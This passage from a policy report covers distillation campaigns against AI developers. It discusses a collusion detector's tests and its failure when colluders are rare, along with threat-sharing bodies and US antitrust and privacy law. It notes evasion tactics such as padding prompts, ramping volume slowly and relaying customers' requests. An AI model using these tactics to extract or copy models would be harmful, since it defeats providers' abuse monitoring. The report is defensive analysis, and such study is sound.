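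To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of the accounts active in a given week with colluding ones. Together, the colluding accounts sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or roughly 33 each, which was typical of the other accounts. In the plain version, all the prompts came from MetaMathQA, a public set of generated maths problems.

The detector first gives each account a fingerprint, a list of numbers that records which topics its prompts keep returning to. It compares this fingerprint with the traffic of the previous four weeks, so that an account doesn't look suspicious merely for asking about something popular. What remains is the account's deviation from ordinary use, after Khilar also removes any shift that all accounts made that week. For two accounts $a$ and $b$ with deviations $y_a$ and $y_b$, the detector then computes

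$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a \rVert\,\lVert y_b \rVert} \quad (a \neq b), \qquad R_{aa} = 0$$

This is close to 1 when both accounts deviate in the same direction, no matter how far each deviates. Setting $R_{aa}$ to zero stops a single user with one obsessive interest from dominating the result. Khilar calls the method "hollowed selection" because it empties the diagonal of the comparison table.

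Finding the leading eigenvector of the whole table, a standard calculation, picks out the accounts that agree most strongly with each other. The detector scores this group by comparing how closely its prompts focus on one broad topic with how much they cluster as near-duplicates. Groups of ordinary users often paste the same text, so a group that covers one topic without much repetition scores higher. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of whole past weeks. Khilar never creates artificial "normal" weeks by shuffling users, because that would erase the homework groups and shared scripts that the detector has to tolerate.

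Khilar had repeatedly adjusted the design on the same weeks of data, which tends to inflate results. So Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in development. Hollowed selection caught the plain campaign in all 17 weeks, and two related detectors caught it in 86% and 97% of them. The false alarm rate was about 2%, twice the intended rate. Khilar repeated the test with a second embedding model and got nearly the same detection rates.

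Seventeen weeks is a small sample for estimating the rate of a rare error. Khilar points out that a detector with no false alarms in 24 weeks could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. The weeks also contained few accounts, between 64 and 252 in most tests, so the 50 colluders were always a large minority. Real campaigns can be harder to detect than the plain version, for example if operators pad their prompts with ordinary text, increase their volume slowly or relay real customers' requests.

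Detection also depended heavily on the subject of the prompts. In the development weeks, an earlier version of the detector caught 93% of the MetaMathQA campaigns and 62% of campaigns made of programming tasks, but only 1% of those that used Alpaca, a set of instructions on many subjects. It also caught coordinated maths questions written by people slightly more often than generated ones. The detector responds to a group of accounts concentrating on an unusual topic, which can happen without extraction, for example when a customer tests a model.

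### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary users coordinate too, usually without intending to. In any week, some group of them will look more coordinated than the rest. Khilar calls the level such groups normally reach the benign-coordination barrier. A provider has to set its detection threshold above this barrier, so it will miss any campaign that scores below the threshold. It can measure the barrier from ordinary traffic alone, without ever having seen a campaign.

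The barrier is absolute when a group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign does. Suppose that such a group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and that the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks without a campaign. Then

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{campaign}) \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

For example, a university course might produce prompts just like those of a maths campaign in one week out of five. If Alder accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign in at most 5% of weeks. A rule that fired more often on the campaign would fire just as often on the course in those weeks, which would exceed the 1% limit. A better algorithm that looks only at prompts can't raise the 5% maximum, because the two sets of prompts are indistinguishable.

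Ordinary traffic doesn't need to match an attack exactly to interfere with detection. In a simulation with 100 accounts, Khilar's detectors caught every campaign until the ordinary traffic contained a tight group of about ten accounts with a common interest, and then they caught none. The ordinary groups scored 83 to 159 for concentration, while the attacks scored 26 to 30.

Real traffic is less extreme, but its level of coordination changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern among accounts with the strongest pattern left after shuffling prompts between them. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks, hardly more than chance, and 2.22 times as strong in the 17 later weeks. WildChat users were individuals chatting with a bot, whereas many API customers run scripts and send templated prompts, so a provider's barrier could be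 considerably higher.

### Why detection fails when colluders are rare

Khilar's most discouraging result for providers is that, in larger populations, no detector combined a usable detection rate with an acceptable number of false alarms. These tests, part of the development data, had 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, of which at most 2.5% were colluders.

To find out why, Khilar kept the 50-account campaign fixed and added increasing numbers of ordinary accounts from different weeks of the year. The thresholds were idealised because Khilar set them using the campaign-free test data, which a working provider wouldn't have in advance. The table gives the share of campaigns caught by hollowed selection and by an earlier method that also gave weight to how far each account strayed. For the last column, Khilar gave the detector the list of colluding accounts and had it score that group directly.

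| Accounts | Colluding share | Caught by earlier method | Caught by hollowed selection | Above threshold when the colluders are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The campaign was distinctive enough to trigger an alarm at every population size, but the detectors scored the wrong accounts. With more ordinary users in the population, the accounts in some benign groups agreed with each other more strongly than the colluders did, and hollowed selection picked one of those groups. At 2,500 accounts and above, the group it picked contained no colluders.

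Khilar tried scoring up to 20 groups in each window instead of one. With idealised thresholds, this found 93 to 100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. With thresholds that a provider could set in practice, false alarms rose to 5% in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, where it caught 53 to 100% of plain campaigns. The method partly succeeded, but the test probably overstated its performance, because mixing accounts from different weeks breaks up groups of users who were all doing the same thing at the same time.

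Alder's problem is harder still, because its 1,200 colluding accounts are about 0.12% of its customers, a quarter of the smallest share in the table. Alder could divide its customers into smaller populations, but it would scatter the colluders unless it already knew how to keep them together. When Khilar split a population into small windows with one colluder in each, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

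### Expanding from known accounts

The detectors did much better when they started with some of the colluding accounts. Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts and had it add the 50 accounts whose deviations most resembled theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of all the colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. Without known accounts to start from, hollowed selection and the earlier method had missed most or all of the campaigns in populations that large.

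A few known accounts help so much because the detector no longer has to identify which of many coordinated groups is suspicious, which is the step that failed before. A homework group may be more tightly coordinated than the campaign, but its prompts won't resemble the known colluders' prompts unless it is working on similar problems.

This result has several weaknesses. The thresholds were again idealised. Khilar also knew that the campaign had 50 accounts, whereas a provider would have to guess when to stop adding more. The published figure counts only the colluders found, not the ordinary users added with them. If all 50 added accounts were new, at least 15 must have belonged to ordinary users, because only 35 colluders were left to find. Khilar didn't repeat the expansion on the 17 untouched weeks.

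Khilar's monitor can supply some of the first accounts when colluders are common. When the earlier version of the detector raised an alarm in the small weekly populations, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, although it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign. At realistic shares of colluders, it can't be relied on to flag any, so the first accounts have to come from other evidence. Khilar proposes finding them through metadata linkage within the provider and didn't test information from another company. But the method doesn't depend on how the provider learned of the first accounts, so this result is the strongest measured reason for a provider to want other providers' indicators.

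Suppose Cedar, the rival developer, finds its part of the campaign first and gives Alder network addresses that match 360, or 30%, of the colluding accounts at Alder. Alder could then look for the other 840 by comparing prompts within its own records. Cedar wouldn't have to send Alder any prompts, and it wouldn't matter if the campaign used Cedar's model for a different job. The addresses would have to be reliable, though. If some belonged to a university, Alder would also be searching for accounts that resembled those of the university's students.

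## What have ISACs and other threat-sharing bodies achieved?

Khilar's results suggest that Alder could find most of a campaign if another company gave it a few reliable suspects to start from. Companies in other industries have exchanged leads like these for more than 25 years, many of them through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body for sharing threat information within one sector. Shared leads have helped companies catch offenders they would probably have missed. But many of the indicators that researchers have measured came late or couldn't be confirmed, and some exchanges depended heavily on one or two members.

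### How an ISAC handles a report

The idea for ISACs comes from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), President Clinton's plan to protect banks, power grids and other infrastructure from attack. It told officials to encourage the infrastructure's owners to set up a private centre that would collect and analyse reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and share the results with industry and a new warning centre at the FBI. The directive left the design to the companies, but suggested modelling the centre on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, with technical expertise and no role in regulation or law enforcement. The directive described a single centre, but several industries formed their own.

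The financial sector's version, FS-ISAC, has over 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. It admits regulated financial firms and their trade associations after vetting them. Its *Operating Rules* bar regulators from its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems.

When a bank notices that someone is trying to take over its customers' accounts, an employee can send FS-ISAC a report with the network addresses involved and a description of the attack. Software checks who sent the report, extracts the technical indicators and compares them with earlier reports and outside databases. Analysts assess the report and prepare an alert for preset groups of members, such as those in one region. The alert doesn't name the bank unless the bank agrees. Members can also get a feed, either included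 in their dues or for a fee, that sends indicators directly to their security software.

The sender gives the information a colour that determines how widely recipients may share it. Recipients can't pass on red information. They can share amber information only with colleagues and contractors who need it, green information with trusted partners in the wider community, and white information with anyone. Unmarked information counts as amber. FS-ISAC promises never to give members' information to its government partners without the sender's permission, though it acknowledges in its rules that a subpoena could force it to disclose some.

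Analysts can also explain whether a threat matters to members. Two days after the US agencies published their September advisory on distillation, WaterISAC, the water industry's ISAC, passed it on in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). WaterISAC's analyst noted that the advice was meant for AI developers and suggested that water utilities ask their AI suppliers how they detect account abuse.

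It is hard to tell how much this protects members. FS-ISAC's review quotes one member whose team had already acted on a supplier's data breach by the time news sites reported it. Such early warning is plausibly valuable, but FS-ISAC chose the quotation, and one anecdote can't show whether members suffer fewer successful attacks than other firms.

### A government exchange that relied on one contributor

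Auditors have studied one US government exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), more closely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created this free, voluntary service in 2016 to let companies and public bodies exchange machine-readable indicators in real time. AIS carries out a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share threat information. That protection currently lasts until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

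The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviews the service every two years. The 2024 audit found that the number of shared indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The next review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extended the figures to 2024.

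| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 150 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 105 |

Most of the collapse came from a federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators and stopped sharing in 2022. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 accounts for most of the recovery. It supplied 89% of that year's indicators in the collection open to everyone and 83% in the one for federal agencies, adding more than 4 million to each. If these were mostly the same indicators, as seems likely, the 2024 total counts millions of them twice.

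The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2020), found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, partly because few participants contributed indicators and CISA had too few staff.

CISA says the service costs an average of $1 million a month to run. At that rate, each indicator cost over $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. Neither figure measures whether any indicator stopped an attack. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* reports that the 2024 audit also criticised gaps in information about the programme's funding.

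The auditors asked 135 participants for their views on the service and heard from only ten, all of them private organisations. Those ten called it useful, but people who ignore a service are less likely to answer questions about it.

The privacy record is better. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act. Protecting privacy would be harder for AI providers, because much of the data they would want to compare concerns customers' accounts.

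### What the shared indicators were worth

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, calls the premise behind threat intelligence "entirely reasonable": companies may be better able to defend themselves if they know which addresses and files attackers have used. Lists of these help only if they cover the threats a company will face and arrive before the attackers switch to new addresses and files.

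*A different cup of TI?* (2020) compared indicators sold by commercial vendors. Few appeared in more than one vendor's feed, and those that did reached the second feed a month later on average. The small overlap could mean that vendors watch different victims, in which case combining their lists would help, or that each vendor misses most of what is happening, or both. If Alder's and Cedar's lists overlapped little, each company would learn more from the other's list, but most suspects would lack confirmation from a second company.

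The largest set of measurements comes from Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*. They collected threat records in STIX, a standard machine-readable format, from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. Removing duplicates reduced 10.4 million records to 6.4 million, or about 2,063 new records a day. The testing firm AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. The two figures aren't counts of quite the same things, but the gap is so large that the public records must have missed most new threats. The sources again had little in common, since only 4.1% of the data was duplicated between them.

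Jin and colleagues measured speed by comparing the records with VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. About 72% of malicious web links appeared in the shared records on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal. Files took much longer. The original sample of Mirai, which hijacked internet-connected devices, took 43 days to reach one source and 55 to reach another. For the WannaCry ransomware, the delays were 96 and 109 days.

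Jin and colleagues also checked each indicator against VirusTotal's scanning engines. At least one engine flagged 97% of web links and 78% of files as malicious, but only 51% of network addresses and 40% of domain names. Addresses are therefore hard to confirm, and Cedar's tip to Alder in the invented campaign consisted entirely of them. The percentages are not error rates, because an address that no engine flags may still be malicious.

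Mistakes were more obvious in the records meant to name an attacker, 19% of which gave the name of a piece of malware or a technique instead. Only 0.09% of the indicators in the older version of the format included a rule that security software could use to detect the attack.

These results come from open sources. Jin and colleagues left out 19 services that were closed to outsiders or charged money, so they didn't measure vetted groups such as FS-ISAC, where members know who is responsible for a report's quality.

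### Sharing signals about users: Lantern and GIFCT

ISACs mostly exchange information about outsiders attacking their members' systems. In an extraction campaign, the attackers are the provider's own customers, which makes it more like the abuse that online platforms face. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, launched in 2023, lets platforms share signals about child sexual exploitation. A signal can be a web link, a keyword, information about an account, or a hash, a code computed from a file so that another company can recognise copies of it.

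By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, including three financial institutions. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, they shared 983,602 signals that year, including 6,941 (0.7%) that were account information. Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web links and 17,778 pieces of content. These numbers exclude anything already removed by the company that shared the signal.

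Meta investigated a network that appeared to be selling abuse material and shared its leads through Lantern. The payments company Block used them to find and close 18 connected Cash App accounts. The Tech Coalition says the transactions would have been hard to recognise as exploitation without Meta's signals and explanation. In another case, the file-hosting company MEGA confirmed a link that Meta had shared, closed four accounts, found more accounts connected with them and shared those leads back. Khilar's expansion method similarly starts with a few known accounts and finds others in a company's own records.

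A company must manually review a signal before sharing it through Lantern. Staff at each recipient must then find a violation of their own company's rules before it acts, so a signal doesn't trigger an automatic ban. Members must also have staff who can investigate signals, and must complete annual training and a compliance review.

The yearly totals are hard to interpret. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists action against 102,082 accounts, more than three times the 2025 figure, even though more companies took part in 2025. The Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how companies use signals and record results, and reports that members shared less account information in 2025. Reporting results is voluntary, so the true totals may be higher. The 2025 report doesn't give the number of signals that recipients rejected as wrong, so nobody can calculate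 a false-positive rate from it.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), another industry body, runs a database of hashes of terrorist material. The database covers 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Members also warn each other when an attack has a significant online element, such as a livestream. They did so seven times in 2024 and, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), 14 times in 2025. The increase may simply mean there were more attacks.

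GIFCT's hashes identify files, whereas some of Lantern's signals point to people. That makes hashes safer to share but less useful against extraction. A company could hash a prompt template and let others search for exact copies, but the hash wouldn't match a relay's ordinary customer requests or the different prompts a campaign sends to each model.

Both programmes have critics, although the available reviews are not fully independent. The Tech Coalition commissioned the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch. BSR warned that laws could pressure companies to act on every signal they receive, which might lead them to do so automatically. It also warned that publishing too much detail could help offenders manipulate the system and encourage governments to demand user data. It suggested showing some information only to a select group.

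That compromise leaves the public relying on people the programme has chosen. The problem is worse with a hash database, because an outsider can't tell from a hash whether the file is propaganda or a journalist's footage of an attack. One bad entry could cause many platforms to remove the same lawful video. In GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group and a terrorism research consortium recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

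### Free riding in a small group

Members of a sharing body can benefit from other companies' reports without contributing any. In the retail industry's ISAC, 59% of members actively shared intelligence in 2025, according to RH-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025*. In Lantern, 15 of the 31 companies shared signals, up from eight the year before.

A large body can still work when some members are passive. FS-ISAC has a category for small American banks and credit unions that want only the most critical warnings. Four AI companies would notice quickly if one of them never contributed, and the others could stop sharing with it, which should make free riding easier to control. But each company would matter as much as the biggest contributors did to AIS. If Cedar left, Alder would lose its only source of information about Cedar's 700 colluding accounts.

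AI companies also have a reason to stay silent that banks seldom have. When safeguards push attackers towards a competitor, as Anthropic's did with Zhipu, the provider has solved part of its problem, and warning the competitor may send the attackers back. The argument for sharing is that a successful copier will compete with all the providers, whichever model it copied. The more a company fears the copier relative to its established rivals, the more this argument will probably persuade it.

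BSR found that Lantern's members still needed dedicated staff to act on the signals they received. Large developers and cloud platforms can afford such staff more easily than a small routing service can, so the routing service may contribute little even if it wants to help.

### Trust between direct competitors

Anonymous submission is the part of the ISAC model least suited to a small group of AI providers. FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*, which govern a separate forum, promise that anonymous submissions "will pose no competitive threat". In a body with 5,000 members, an unnamed alert could have come from almost any of them. In a group of four, a recipient can narrow the source to at most three members, and an alert about attempts to extract Alder's hidden reasoning would identify Alder even without a name.

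But AI companies may have less need to hide attacks, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published accounts of campaigns against them. They have more reason to protect information about their customers. Removing Cedar's name from a report would not protect a legitimate Cedar customer whose address was in it.

A stricter limit on recipients would help more. When a signal concerns a child who appears to have abused other children, Lantern's members take extra care to verify it and share it directly with the relevant company. Anthropic sent some details of the dating-app fraud only to the AI companies involved. Cedar could likewise send a lead to Alder alone if the evidence pointed to Alder's model. This works only if the sender knows which other providers a campaign is using.

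Government involvement could weaken trust further. According to BSR, Lantern's members agree not to accept contributions to the database from governments, and must report within 14 days any government attempt to gain access. FS-ISAC works with government agencies but lets senders control what the agencies receive. AI providers would need similar rules if governments joined their exchange, which the NSA, CISA and FBI want to happen.

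Companies also need to show that they are not using security as cover for dividing up the market. FS-ISAC bans members from discussing prices, sales and business plans, and from organising boycotts. Each member decides for itself what to do with an alert. AI providers could adopt the same rules, but a mistake would be more harmful than in banking, because a business blocked by all three leading AI developers may have no comparable alternative, while one rejected by a bank has many others to try.

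### Speed and context

The month's delay between commercial feeds would make many leads useless against extraction. Zhipu's campaign lasted ten days, so a provider that received the campaign's addresses a month later could only search for them in old logs, if it still had those logs. The web links in Jin and colleagues' study show that at least some kinds of indicator can be shared the same day.

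Lantern's safeguards make it harder to act quickly. In 2025, 22 members used its web interface, five connected their software to it directly, and four had not finished setting up access. If Alder received leads to 360 accounts and an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 60 hours. Several analysts could finish in two or three days, but by then a campaign could have moved to new accounts. Reviewing linked accounts as a group would be faster, but would risk treating an innocent account like the others in the group.

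Good context can reduce that work. In the 14 interviews reported in *A different cup of TI?*, security professionals seemed to care more about saving analysts' time than about detecting as many threats as possible. Poor coverage bothered them less than researchers had assumed. CISA similarly says in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that AIS originally prioritized speed, but that practitioners now value context and precision more than volume.

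This lesson should carry over well. If Cedar sends only a list of addresses, Alder can't easily distinguish a shared proxy from a university. If Cedar adds the dates, the kind of fraud it found and how confident it is, Alder knows what to look for in its own records. The Tech Coalition also wants Lantern's members to send several signals about each offender, so that a recipient has more chances of finding a match. It wants them to concentrate on recent events that other companies may not have dealt with yet.

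### Checking whether a lead was right

A provider can improve its leads only if recipients report what they found. In Lantern, 21 companies reported results in 2025, up from nine in 2024, mostly through an annual survey. The Tech Coalition plans to collect results throughout the year and to record when a signal matches an account that the recipient had already found. In one such case, Meta's signals pointed to accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, which gave both companies more confidence in their decisions.

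Suppose Cedar's addresses match 500 accounts at Alder. Alder investigates and concludes that 360 of them (72%) are colluding and the other 140 belong to students at a university. If Alder reports this, Cedar can withdraw the university's address before another provider acts on it. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a recipient that finds a mistake has to persuade the uploader to correct it.

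AI providers would find it harder to reach such conclusions. When MEGA received a link, a reviewer could open it and confirm that it led to abuse material. Alder can't confirm model extraction by reading an account's prompts, so it would need separate evidence, such as a shared payment card or stolen login credentials.

Feedback between providers can become circular. One provider might close an account mainly because another suspected it, and the other might then count the closure as confirmation. To prevent this, each provider would have to record what it knew before receiving a lead, and report separately which suspects it confirmed from its own evidence.

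## What do AI developers share now, and what does the law allow?

The largest American AI developers can already warn each other about threats through a shared organization. Its work on extraction has stayed narrow because the developers fear violating antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Privacy law also limits sharing, depending on what a company sends and who receives it.

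### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a deal, signed by every member firm, that covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are one example.
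- Threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it. Members can share suspected attackers, methods of attack and cyber-threat indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The announcement doesn't mention extraction, but parts of a campaign fit these categories. A trick for recovering hidden reasoning is a vulnerability, and the network addresses behind a pool of fake accounts could be threat indicators. Extraction fits the stated purpose less well. The Forum calls the sharing "narrowly scoped" and aims it at risks to national security and public safety, whereas copying a model to sell a cheaper one mainly does commercial harm, unless the copy also spreads dangerous abilities.

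Sharing is voluntary, and only members take part. Alder, Birch and Cedar could belong to such a body, since Amazon and Microsoft host other companies' models. The routing service with the other 300 colluding accounts probably could not. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum's members include neither start-ups nor SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. At least one target named in the September advisory is therefore outside the agreement.

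As early examples of its work, the Forum says it helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse. Both companies had chosen to publish this material, and public material is much easier to share than records about customers.

### What the companies have confirmed about extraction

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect extraction attempts. It cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, then wrote that the companies had "announced" the plan, in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (8 April 2026). That wording makes the news sound more official than Bloomberg's report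 did.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave the clearest statement on the record in June, in testimony to a House subcommittee. Just Security quotes him as saying that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He therefore confirmed that members had discussed detection, but not that they were exchanging lists of suspects.

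Anthropic's exchanges with other companies about its February findings and the dating-app fraud may have taken place outside the Forum.

A Just Security article says flatly that US companies aren't working together to stop extraction. Its authors helped develop a bill that would relax antitrust law to allow this cooperation, so they have a reason to emphasise its absence. Their account and Bloomberg's could both be true if the companies compare some signs of extraction but don't plan a joint response.

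### What the US government has offered

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft plan for it was still circulating among agencies and there was no timeline. The government doesn't appear to have opened the centre since.

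Andersen wanted the centre designed well enough that companies wouldn't feel the need to set up a parallel group. Two months later, three of the companies it would serve were reportedly using the Forum. The centre might not have met their needs anyway, because its purpose under the Action Plan was to spread warnings across critical infrastructure, such as power and water, which is a different job from comparing suspicious customers between AI developers.

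Other government groups also focus on infrastructure. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and essential services will exchange information about software vulnerabilities. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that CISA, which runs the government's existing indicator exchange, is missing from the White House's AI task force.

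The administration addressed extraction directly on 23 April, in a memorandum from Michael Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies. He accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the government planned to tell AI companies what it knew about the campaigns' tactics. Kratsios also promised that the government would help companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable.

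*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) calls these steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese labs. Uren would have added tighter controls on chip exports. Those controls might slow a copier's training, but they wouldn't help Alder find colluding accounts.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told US AI companies to detect extraction by correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and "API aggregators", a term that covers routing services. Alder, Birch, Cedar and the routing service would need to run this kind of search together. But an advisory can't change the law, so a customer or competitor could still sue a company that followed it.

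### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most exchanges of information by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

If Cedar sends Alder the addresses of suspected fake accounts and Alder decides for itself what to do about them, the harm to competition is probably small. The risk is greater if the shared information reveals who Cedar's real customers are or how much they buy. It is greater still if Alder and Cedar agree to refuse the same customer, because a court could treat that agreement as a boycott.

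Companies worried about similar risks when they began sharing information about hackers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, tried to reassure them with a joint statement. The agencies wrote that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They were referring to technical data, such as a malware signature, which reveals little about a company's prices or plans.

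Copying a product through its public interface is less clearly a cyber threat in this sense, because the copier receives answers that the provider sells, and much of the damage comes from later competition. But campaigns also use stolen keys, stolen cards and false identities, and a warning about those resembles the reports banks already exchange. FDD notes that the statement didn't cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Records of how much each suspect account used a model could reveal such details and affect prices.

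Several things make company lawyers more cautious. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. After lawmakers introduced the antitrust bill in July, Just Security reported that the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a plan, but Just Security says the answer often takes months, and Zhipu's campaign lasted ten days. The agencies also can't stop private companies or states from suing.

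Just Security regards antitrust fears as a central obstacle to sharing, but acknowledges that rivalry also plays a part. An outsider can't easily tell how often a lawyer's objection is what stops a company from sharing, rather than an excuse.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2014 statement left too much uncertainty, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the next year. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or the government for cybersecurity purposes. It exempts that sharing from antitrust law and protects companies from lawsuits over it. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

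The Act is in force, but only until 11 December 2026. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since passed a series of short extensions. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the latest one in September. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal. Paul wants to add a ban on government pressure over what social media platforms publish. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035.

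Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that existing members share about as much as before. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A group of AI providers would be one such new organisation.

Even if the Act were made permanent, it might not cover every part of an extraction campaign. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its information. An attack on hidden reasoning arguably threatens confidentiality, and stolen keys give unauthorised access. But the definition excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. If a copier opened an account in its own name, paid for it and trained a model on the answers,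 the provider's main complaint would be that the copier broke its terms. The provider might argue that a business contract isn't a consumer agreement, but it would still have to show harm to the system or its information.

Daniel believes the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but would like Congress to mention distillation explicitly. Just Security, however, says the Act doesn't cover current AI risks. Daniel's reading seems more plausible for campaigns that use stolen credentials, and Just Security's for copying through paid accounts. Since the Anthropic campaigns involved fraudulent accounts, many real leads would fall between these two cases.

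The Act also expressly gives no permission for boycotts or for exchanging prices or customer lists. Cedar could therefore send an indicator for one of its colluding accounts, but the Act wouldn't cover giving Alder its whole customer list to check for suspicious names.

### Bills that would change the rules

The bill most relevant to joint detection is the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced it on 23 July, and Representatives Latta and Whitesides introduced a House version. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or help each other with certain AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, but only if it poses a significant threat to national security. It would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model.

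A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. That could be difficult for an extraction lead, because Cedar may know that 700 accounts are working together without knowing which company, or even which country, is behind them. A group running a fraud like the dating-app scheme probably wouldn't qualify unless it also created one of the listed risks.

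The bill also protects joint action less broadly than it protects sharing. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the practices that would remain illegal. It says companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", whereas Just Security says the notice requirement applies to coordinated delays. Alder and Cedar could therefore tell each other about suspects with more confidence, but agreeing to ban them would remain risky.

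Two other bills take different approaches. One, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. An agreed definition would help providers decide which leads are worth sending.

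Congress had not yet passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen also wanted sanctions on the Chinese labs involved. In October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put the labs on its main trade blacklist over distillation.

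### Prompts and account records in US privacy law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts disclosures by companies that carry, store or process communications for the public. The restrictions are stricter for the content of a communication than for records about the customer who sent it.

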